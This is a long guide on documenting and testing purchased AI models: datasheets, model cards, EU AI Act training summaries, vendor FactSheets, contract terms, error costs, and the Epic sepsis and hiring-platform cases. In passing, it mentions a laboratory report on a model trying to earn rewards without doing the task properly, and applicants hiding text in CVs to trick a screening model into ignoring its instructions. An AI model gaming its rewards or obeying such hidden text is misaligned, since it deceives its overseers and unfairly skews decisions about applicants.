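Some people are missing from the data. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country. *Integrating health equity in artificial intelligence for public health in Canada* reports that available health datasets often exclude Indigenous people, among others. The number of records doesn't reveal such gaps, since a vendor can truthfully advertise two million applications even if only forty came from people over 60.

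*Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets*, a review of recordings of how people walk, recommends that when a demographic variable is missing, the datasheet state whether the creators never collected it, collected it but did not release it, or left it out for ethical reasons. If the vendor holds the data but will not release it, a deployer can still ask the vendor to run a test on it, which is impossible if nobody collected the data.

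Leaving race or sex out of the data doesn't stop a model from using them indirectly, because other inputs, such as postcode, act as proxies for them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a credit model that refuses creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

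Take a hypothetical lender with 1,000 applicants from each of two districts. In the north 800 belong to a minority, and in the south 100 do. The lender deletes the ethnicity column, and the model learns to subtract 20 points from every northern applicant. The average deduction is then

minority applicants: 800 ÷ 900 × 20 ≈ 17.8 points

everyone else: 200 ÷ 1,100 × 20 ≈ 3.6 points

The lender can test how much the inputs reveal about ethnicity by training a second model to predict it from them. If that model does clearly better than guessing, some of the inputs, alone or in combination, are proxies for ethnicity. The lender needs the ethnicity of at least some applicants to run this test, so it can't do so if it has deleted the column everywhere.

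Whether to remove a proxy depends partly on whether it is relevant to the task. Ferrara observes that education, for example, may correlate with gender and still be relevant. A forklift licence may well be more common among men, but an employer filling a forklift job has to ask for one. The employer would struggle to justify using a postcode in the same way. Removing proxies from the inputs would not have been the right repair for the health-care model, because its main fault was in the label.

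### How much documentation exists

Published datasets usually come with some description, but it seldom covers what matters most to the people in them. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, which first appeared in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of the 25 most popular datasets from each of four public repositories. Very few of the 100 pages had more than half of the recommended information.

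| Information | Share of datasets that provide it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| What each record represents | 92% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| How they sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When they collected the data | 19% |
| Consent (only the 38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses the creators advise against | 2% |
| Possible effects on the people described | 0% |

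The repository's form had a large influence on what was documented. Nearly every dataset had an entry for an item if the repository provided a field for it, and otherwise the item was usually missing. An organisation that wants its suppliers to describe their labels can therefore make considerable progress by asking about them on its purchasing form.

Newer studies find a similar pattern. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) analysed data cards, which are similar to datasheets but shorter, and found the technical fields much better filled in than those on privacy, legal matters and limitations. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) counted 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, the largest open repository. Of these datasets, 12.9% had a tag for the task and 10.2% had one for the language. Such tags are catalogue entries that give far less information than a datasheet, and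 many of the datasets are probably private experiments that nobody meant to document.

Full datasheets are rare. Heinke and colleagues searched papers, code repositories and project pages and found 176, 11 of which described health datasets. Of the 1,332 papers they analysed that cite *Datasheets for Datasets*, fewer than 5% contained or mentioned a datasheet. Their search would have missed datasheets that companies keep private, so actual use is higher, but outsiders cannot benefit from those datasheets.

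Medical products are not much better documented, even though regulators examine them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by 2023, and found demographic information for 4.5%. For the 168 devices authorised in 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found race or ethnicity in 15.5% of the public summaries. The two studies counted slightly different things, and the people in a device's clinical study may not resemble those in its training data. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* found that 60.7% of 201 papers on language models that predict mental health did not give the number of participants.

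The effort required is part of the explanation. Heinke and colleagues needed more than 15 people and over two months to complete one Healthsheet, a version of the datasheet for health data, and they call for tools that automate some of the work. Gebru and colleagues oppose automation because they want creators to think about what they are doing. The two positions could be reconciled by having software count records and missing values, while people spend the time saved on why the values are missing and whether the label fits the goal. A common format might also help, and *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) works with one candidate, a "zero draft" from September 2025 for a standard on documenting datasets and models.

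### Models built on undisclosed data

Suppose the vendor rebuilds its screening product on a general-purpose language model licensed from an AI laboratory. The laboratory trained the model on a vast body of text and has published no datasheet, so the vendor can't answer most of the seven groups of questions either.

The employer can still ask about what the vendor controls: which model and version it uses, what hiring records it used for any further training, and what instructions it gives the model. If the vendor has only instructed the model to rate each applicant's suitability from 1 to 10, the product has no target label in the usual sense, because no recorded outcome defines a correct rating. The instruction takes the label's place, so the employer should examine it just as closely and ask whether anyone has compared the ratings with how well people did the job. The employer should also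 write a datasheet for its own test cases, which now have to provide most of the evidence, and use the contract to require the vendor to give notice before changing the underlying model.

The vendor's duties under the EU AI Act will eventually strengthen the employer's position, but it may be hard to tell whether a vendor has met its duty to use representative data. *Navigating uncharted waters*, an article on radiology, notes that a leading checklist for medical imaging research gives no clear guidance on how to show that a dataset is representative.

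Article 53 of the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers the provider and the model, the sources of data (public datasets, private and licensed data, web pages, users' data and synthetic data), and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data* reports that providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

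Laboratories were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored the five on up to 242 points of detail. The Swiss model family Apertus scored highest for transparency, at 92.9%, and Phi-4 lowest, at 33.3%. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". By August the same research group had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI had published theirs by then, but the group had trouble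 finding them. The group has since found 80 summaries, and the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* notes report that the EU's AI Office is investigating compliance.

The employer would learn little about hiring even from a perfect summary. The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and asked for a narrative account instead of technical detail. Maynard, who compiled the summaries into a dataset, notes in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that they give the amount of data only in broad bands. The rules also require less disclosure about licensed data, as Slaughter and May's *Just in time* explains, so a summary can score highly while disclosing little. Bria AI's summary scored 94.7% for usefulness partly because its model uses only licensed data and the form therefore required little information. The Commission will not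 audit the summaries' content, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, though it can act on complaints.

Some entries are still useful. The summary for the Polish model Bielik describes data from Polish and EU law and administration, and Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, which would interest a Polish benefit office choosing a model. The part on users' data is the most relevant to the invented employer. If the laboratory trains on what customers type, the CVs that recruiters submit could end up in the next model's training data, so the employer should check whether its contract rules that out.

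## Writing a model card and checking a vendor's claims

A datasheet describes the data behind a model. The hypothetical employer would read the vendor's model card to learn what the finished model is for and how often it is wrong. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a one- to two-page record. Because the vendor writes the card about its own product, the employer also needs a way to tell a well-supported card from an advertisement.

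### The nine parts of a model card

The table lists the nine parts, the evidence a buyer can ask for to support each, and what an honest vendor might write for the screening model.

| Part | Evidence behind it | Entry for the screening model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Release notes for the version the buyer will receive | Version 3.2, March 2026; combines several hundred decision trees; address for complaints |
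| Intended use | Tests on the same kind of job and applicant | Two versions below |
| Factors (groups and conditions that may affect performance) | A reason for each factor included or left out | Sex and age. Ethnicity and disability also matter, but we hold no data on them |
| Metrics | A reason for the choice of measure and threshold | Miss rate: of the applicants whom recruiters invited, the share that the model scored below 60. Each miss could cost someone an interview |
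| Evaluation data | A datasheet for the test set; proof that the vendor kept it out of training | 4,000 warehouse applications to a sixth employer in late 2025. Recruiters invited 1,000 of the applicants without seeing the scores |
| Training data | A datasheet, or at least the mix of groups in the data | Warehouse applications to five employers. The label is a recruiter's invitation to interview |
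| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations, with margins of error | Two versions below |
| Ethical considerations | A record of who reviewed the risks and what they changed | The scores affect people's livelihoods. We deleted applications without a fixed address, so scores for homeless applicants may be unreliable |
| Caveats and recommendations | A list of the tests that nobody has run | Nobody has compared the scores with job performance. Test the model on your own applicants first |

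Under "factors", the vendor should list both the groups that could matter and the groups for which it has results, and explain any difference. Mitchell and colleagues did this in a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. They named skin type as relevant but reported results only by sex and age, because their photographs had no labels for skin type. Even those results showed that the model was wrong much more often when it classified older men as smiling than when it classified people in other groups as smiling.

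"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also suggests using two test sets when the people in a workplace are very alike: one that resembles them, and one that includes people on whom the model might do worse. With only the first set, an employer whose applicants are nearly all young men would not learn how the model would score a 55-year-old woman.

Another sample card covers a commercial model that rates how abusive an online comment is. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". After the developers worked on the problem, version 5 handled those words more evenly. The version number belongs at the top of the card because a customer who relied on the card for one version while using the other would have been badly misinformed.

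### Weak and strong entries

A weak entry for intended use might be: "Helps employers find the best talent faster. Customers remain responsible for their own hiring decisions." It is weak because no use of the model would contradict it.

A strong entry might read: "Ranks applications for warehouse picking and packing jobs, so that a recruiter can decide which to read first. Do not use it for office jobs, for applications in languages other than English, or to reject people whose applications nobody has read." The employer would learn from this entry that it is misusing the model by scoring 400 finance applicants and by leaving every application below the threshold unread.

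For quantitative analyses, the weak entry is "94% accurate in internal testing, with no significant bias". The strong entry is a table of results at a threshold of 60:

| Group | Invited by recruiters | Scored below 60 | Miss rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 50 | 500 | 50 | 10% | 8% to 13% |
| Women under 50 | 300 | 36 | 12% | 9% to 16% |
| Men aged 50 or over | 150 | 27 | 18% | 13% to 25% |
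| Women aged 50 or over | 50 | 15 | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| All | 1,000 | 128 | 12.8% | 11% to 15% |

Both entries could describe the same test. If the model also gave scores of 60 or more to 112 people whom the recruiters had not invited, it disagreed with the recruiters on 128 + 112 = 240 of the 4,000 applications, or 6%. The figure of 94% would then be true, but it doesn't show that the model missed nearly a third of the older women whom recruiters wanted to meet.

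Separate results for men and women would also have hidden most of this. The miss rate is 11.8% for all men and 14.6% for all women, a gap that few buyers would question. The interval is wide for older women because the test included only 50 whom recruiters had invited, and a good vendor would test more. Even the strong entry measures only agreement with recruiters, not job performance.

### What the EU's technical file adds

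The EU AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to keep a much longer document than a model card, with its contents set out in Annex IV. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) summarises the required contents as the system's intended purpose and interactions, and records of its design, data use, testing procedures, performance metrics, risk management and plan for monitoring after sale.

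A good model card covers the purpose, the metrics and part of the data and testing, but has little room for the rest. The card for the screening model does not explain how the model exchanges data with the employer's recruitment software, why the vendor chose this design over another, or what the vendor will do if miss rates rise next year. Lucaj and colleagues conclude that neither model cards nor similar templates fully meet the Act's requirements.

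Lucaj and colleagues propose separate documents for the data, the model and the application, meaning the product in which someone uses the model. Each team writes about its own work and refers to the other documents instead of copying them. Every version of a document is frozen, so that people can later reconstruct the state of the system at a given date. This would help the employer if an applicant rejected in 2027 brought a claim in 2029, after several updates. Lucaj and colleagues revised the templates after feedback from people in several companies and tried them on real cases, including a safety system for construction sites. The duties have not started, so it is not yet known whether the authorities will accept such documents.

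The vendor keeps the technical file for the authorities, so an employer that wants the underlying test reports has to ask for them in the contract.

### Why a laboratory's system card is not enough

If the vendor rebuilds its product on a general-purpose language model, it may offer as evidence the laboratory's system card, the longer report that an AI laboratory publishes with such a model. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety, including tests by outside organisations, biological and cyber risks, and deception. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 covered the risks of letting the model act on its own, the model's attempts to earn rewards without doing the task properly, and the model's own welfare. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasised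 the environmental footprint and safeguards, among other things.

An employer could read all of this and still not know how often the model would overlook a good warehouse worker. The laboratory can't know either, because it has not seen the applicants, the vendor's instructions to the model or the employer's threshold.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) separates evidence about a general-purpose model from evidence about the service that a company builds on it. It notes that test scores can change significantly with the wording of the instructions. If the vendor replaces "rate this applicant's suitability from 1 to 10" with "list reasons to reject this applicant", the ratings and shortlists may change even though the laboratory's model and its system card stay the same.

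They also warn that a claim to support many languages does not show which ones the developer tested. The published results they compiled for a version of OLMo 2, an open model, covered only English, so they would be no evidence of how well the model handles CVs written in Polish.

The screening product therefore needs its own card. It should name the laboratory's model and version, reproduce the vendor's instructions, describe how the software turns the model's answer into a score, and give results for real applications. The vendor can refer to the system card for matters that only the laboratory could test, such as how easily someone can trick the model into ignoring its instructions, which an applicant might try by hiding text in a CV.

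### How complete published cards are

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early study of model cards. On 1 October 2022, the open repository Hugging Face held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
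|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A model card can include a section without covering the topic well. Developers who reported test results tended to give one figure for the whole test set, with no results by group. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appear to have been written automatically by software, which is another sign that developers document what their tools make easy.

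Writing a model card doesn't take long if the work it describes has already been done. For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took about 40 minutes. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar models. A vendor that has never tested its model on older women would need more than 40 minutes to write a card that covers them, because it would have to run the tests first.

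In some samples, more recent cards contain more information. Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 cards from Hugging Face and found that over 90% covered evaluation metrics. About 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially, and a similar share mentioned uses to avoid. The rise since 2022 may be due as much to how researchers chose cards and counted their contents as to better habits among developers. The cards were also hard to compare because developers used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

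Language models can now write model cards. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, used one to draft cards for 48 models from each model's files and research papers. They found that 54% of the drafts were entirely correct and most of the others had only minor errors. The drafts resembled the originals least in sections that call for judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. The models were among the most popular on Hugging Face and already had long cards, so a draft for an obscure commercial product would probably be worse. A buyer can no longer take a complete, well-written card as a sign that somebody thought about the model's limits.

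Documentation scores for the largest developers depend heavily on what the scorer counts. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, and xAI, the developer of Grok, was among the companies that scored about 80%. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. The first scheme gives 45% of its points for safety tests and severe risks, which xAI reported at length. The second has 100 equally weighted indicators, 34 of them on the resources behind a model, such as data, labour and computing power.

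Neither number would help the employer much. In the first scheme, tests for fairness and bias are worth 3% of the points, so a laboratory could publish no such tests and still score 97%.

The index covers 13 companies, and its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers changed the indicators and made several stricter, which accounts for part of the fall. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

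Business customers can take some encouragement from the index, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. IBM scored 95, so a company can score high and still run a business. However, Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a buyer can't tell whether a model solved the questions or had already seen the answers.

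Published test results are hard to check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 of them for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length or the "temperature", which controls how much the model's answers vary at random. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and test, the outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers gave none.

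Independent confirmation is also rare. Only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the model-test pairs. Reuel and colleagues could compare results on the same measure from more than one organisation in 181 cases, and the results differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of them. The threshold makes no allowance for chance, so some of these differences mean little. A vendor that quotes a laboratory's published score for its underlying model is usually relying on a figure that nobody else has reproduced.

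### Thirty-nine FactSheets from government suppliers

Vendors might be more forthcoming when a customer asks them directly. The best evidence comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments that formed in 2023 and now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its AI FactSheet asks vendors 23 open-ended questions about topics such as training data, performance and intended use. The form adapts an idea from IBM, whose original 2019 FactSheets described a whole AI service instead of a single model.

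In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed all 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, then settled their disagreements.

Vendors scored best on intended use and its limits, where 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score, often with a clear description of a task such as supporting the review of building permits. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One vendor of software that recognises objects in city streets wrote that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods". Another vendor, which got the middle score, explained that its chatbot was trained on pages that its government customers had published on their websites.

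The sheets were weakest on performance. Twenty-one contained no results, although 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". One vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time", which does not show whether the reports were correct. No vendor got the top score on performance metrics, and none reported a test on publicly available data.

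The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable register, and vendors saw them as a way to attract customers. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Vendors also worried that competitors would use freedom of information requests to obtain whatever they wrote to a government, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Others could not answer because they had built their products on another company's model and knew little about its data.

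Buyers did not always ask for more detail. One city finance specialist cared about whether a product solved the problem and did not want technical detail. Buyers and vendors both acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret it. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked whether the sheets were complete, so a vague answer could pass.

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the sheets are still useful because they give the buyer and the vendor a shared vocabulary and a starting point for questions. For example, one vendor wrote that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", and an official could then ask who the reviewers are and what they check. One official recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone,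 and governments to add independent audits, pilots and their own tests.

The interviews make it plausible that the sheets start useful conversations, but Kuehnert and colleagues do not report how often those conversations led a vendor to produce the missing results. The vendors and agencies they studied had also chosen to join the coalition, so other vendors may well disclose less. Much of the reluctance to disclose came from fear of publication, so a private employer that offers to keep the answers confidential may get better ones than a city would. The employer should still reserve the right to show them to auditors, regulators and courts.

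### Questions and contract terms for a buyer

If a vendor's answer is vague, the buyer can ask for something specific and then put what the vendor offers into the contract. The answers in this table resemble those in the FactSheets, and the contract terms are suggestions for the invented employer.

| Vendor's answer | Follow-up question | Contract term |
|---|---|---|
| "We update the model frequently" | Which version will score our applicants, and which version did you test? | The contract names the version of the model and of any laboratory's model beneath it. The vendor records the version with every score |
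| "Over 90% accurate in internal tests" | 90% of what? Whose applications did you use, and how many came from women over 50? | The vendor supplies the test report and a datasheet for the test data, and lets an auditor inspect the records |
| "Our AI partner handles model updates" | How much warning does your partner give you? | The vendor gives 30 days' written notice of changes to the model, its instructions or the default threshold |
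| "Performance depends on your use case" | May we test it on ours? | The employer may run its own past applications through the model before signing and after every update |

Vendors will often object to the term on test data, because the records describe real applicants who never agreed to let another employer read them. The employer needs the number of applicants in each group, the jobs they applied for, the dates, the source of the correct answers and the results, but not the applicants' names. A vendor that withholds even the number of women over 50 as a trade secret probably hasn't counted them.

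Notice of changes is harder to secure when the product depends on a laboratory's model. The vendor can't promise 30 days' notice if the laboratory gives it only ten. The vendor can still promise to pass on any notice within two working days, to keep the old version running for as long as the laboratory offers it, and to pause automatic scoring if a change takes effect before the employer has tested it. The vendor fully controls changes to the instructions, so the employer has no reason to accept less than the full 30 days for those.

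The right to test should come with enough access to make the test realistic. A demonstration on ten sample CVs the vendor selected is of little use. The employer could instead submit 500 past finance applications and 500 past warehouse applications, with the names removed, and compare the scores with its recruiters' decisions and with the job performance of those it hired. The contract should forbid the vendor to train on these applications and allow the employer to repeat the test without warning, since a vendor that knows which applications are coming could prepare for them.

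A small employer may not be able to negotiate any of this with a large software company. It can ask other customers what they found, as Kuehnert and colleagues suggest governments do, or join with those customers to negotiate. If it can get only one extra term, the right to leave without a fee after a failed test may be the most valuable, because notice of a harmful update doesn't help much if the employer has to keep paying for the model.

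## Testing whether the predictions are good enough for the decision

A right to test the vendor's model is worth little until the organisation has decided what result would count as a pass. The same model can be good enough for one decision and much too crude for another, so the test starts with the decision:

1. Name the action that a score will trigger. Estimate what each kind of error costs, and who bears the cost.
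2. Choose a baseline, such as what staff achieve now or what a simple rule would achieve.
3. Test the model on the organisation's own recent cases, which the vendor must not have used in training, and report the margin of error.
4. Run the model silently on live cases, storing the scores where staff can't see them, before anyone acts on one.

Before it sees any results, the organisation should write down how well the model must perform to be used, because people who have already paid for a model tend to find almost any result acceptable.

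### What a flag is worth

Suppose a benefit office receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. A model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags, here 160 ÷ 200 = 80%. The miss rate on a model card is the share it fails to flag, here 20%. Specificity is the share of honest claims that the model does not flag, here 8,820 ÷ 9,800 = 90%. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 160 ÷ 1,140 ≈ 14%, so about six out of seven flagged claimants are honest.

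Precision depends on the base rate, which here is the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Many people expect much higher precision because they overlook how low that share is. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, the same model would flag 800 fraudulent and 900 honest claims, and its precision would be 47%. In a vendor's demonstration with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, its precision would be 89%.

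Overall accuracy isn't a useful measure here. The model classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 89.8%, but a program that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a risk score for defendants awaiting trial, built on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use the score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so thresholds that suited the original data lead courts to detain too many people.

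### Putting a price on each error

Whether 14% is good enough depends on what happens to a flagged claim. Suppose it costs £50 in staff time for an officer to review each one, and each fraud found saves £2,000. Reviewing all 1,140 claims costs £57,000 and saves £320,000, so the model is worth using.

Now suppose the office stops payment on every flagged claim until the claimant proves that it is honest. Each wrongful stop does, say, £500 of harm through late rent and borrowing. The total harm is 980 × £500 = £490,000, more than the £320,000 saved, and honest claimants bear all of it. Stopping a payment breaks even only when the chance of fraud is at least

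500 ÷ (500 + 2,000) = 20%

The office could raise the threshold until 20% of the claims above it were fraudulent, though it would miss more fraud. To find that threshold, it needs calibrated scores. A model is calibrated if about 20% of the claims it scores at 20% turn out to be fraudulent, about 40% of those at 40%, and so on. The office can check this by sorting past claims into bands by score and counting the frauds in each band.

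The £500 is the least certain number in the calculation, since nobody can price an eviction exactly. Decision curve analysis repeats the calculation over a range of break-even points. If the model is worthwhile only when a wrongful stop costs almost nothing, the office can reject it without agreeing on a price.

### Baselines and sample sizes

Officers who picked 1,140 claims at random would find about 23 frauds, so the model's 160 is about seven times as many. Current practice is a more demanding comparison. If officers already review claims with a recent change of address and find 140 frauds in the same number of reviews, the model adds only 20.

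A simple rule can predict nearly as well as a complicated model. COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict reoffending, had access to 137 pieces of information about each defendant. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Dressel and Farid in which a formula with two inputs did nearly as well, and people with little or no experience of criminal justice were as accurate as COMPAS. *Psychological AI* describes one way to build a simple rule for predicting who will miss a court date: select a few inputs, fit a regression and round the results. If a complicated model is only slightly better than such a rule, an organisation has a good reason to use the rule, because staff can explain it and claimants can check it.

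The test also has to include enough cases of the rarer kind. A sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 20 frauds. If the model flagged 16 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 58% to 92%. With all 10,000 claims and 200 frauds, the interval for the same sensitivity would run from 74% to 85%. The office should therefore choose a sample large enough to include the number of frauds it needs, and it must investigate some randomly chosen unflagged claims to find frauds the model missed.

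### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case of local testing involves a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, sells the model. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the first version by the time Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

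They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63 at Michigan.

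The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified 183 who had not received antibiotics in time, so its alerts could have improved on existing care in only 7% of cases.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. Its figure therefore did not measure how well the tool warns doctors before they notice sepsis themselves, which is what a hospital wants. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful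 one.

These results no longer apply to hospitals that have moved to the second version, which Epic released in 2022 and which a hospital can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It outperformed the first version at every site, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a review of outside tests in which the sepsis model's AUC averaged 0.65. Epic replied that the studies had mostly covered its first-generation models.

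The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would have needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases without knowing it.

Wong, Currey and colleagues collected their data after the hospitals had switched the model on. Their definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Some alerts may therefore have looked correct only because they prompted those orders. Sepsis rates did not change after the launch, so the effect was probably small, but a silent run, in which doctors don't see the alerts, avoids it.

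Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, tested the model this way before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software scored patients on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024, with the scores hidden from clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 on the sepsis definition used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85 on two others in official use. A score of 60 out of 100 did not mean a 60% risk, and precision did not rise above 50% at any threshold. Decision curve analysis found a benefit only where false alarms did very little harm.

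A model's measured performance can depend heavily on whether the tester evaluates whole hospitalisations or individual predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the sepsis model silently at three hospitals near Boston, without local retraining. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one, when they judged each hospitalisation by its highest score, as many studies do. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, when they judged the predictions hour by hour.

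The first method overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, it counts only the last eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically left within five hours, which gave the model little time to flag them wrongly. Nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the second method is closer to what they see at work. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert overload, cut the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

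| Test | Version | AUC per patient | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues, Michigan | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues, four health systems | Second, retrained locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, silent run | Second, retrained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, silent run | Second, not retrained | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

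The rows use different thresholds and definitions, so they are not a strict ranking. The AUC rose far more than the precision, largely because sepsis, like fraud in the benefit example, is rare. None of these studies measured whether the second version saved lives.

### The same CV, scored twice

All these tests assume that a model gives the same case the same score each time, but some hiring products built on language models don't. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports tests the campaign group ran earlier that year on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group created ten identical job listings for a legal officer and sent each one the same CV under a different test candidate. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Its scores for another CV, sent for a technologist's job, ranged from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal's scores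 varied less. It gave eight of ten identical technologist applications a match of 28%, but the other two got different scores.

Privacy International then set a threshold of 6 on Talenteria. Two of the identical legal officers scored below it while others passed. The software should have rejected those two but left them uncategorised, along with one who had scored 7. The platform's automated video interview was also inconsistent, giving the same script of answers scores from 4.9 to 6.0.

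CVs written by ChatGPT also scored higher than the human ones on both platforms, even though one ChatGPT CV had a placeholder in square brackets where the applicant's degree should have been. A model can be repeatable and still give high scores for the wrong things, so repeatability is only a minimum requirement.

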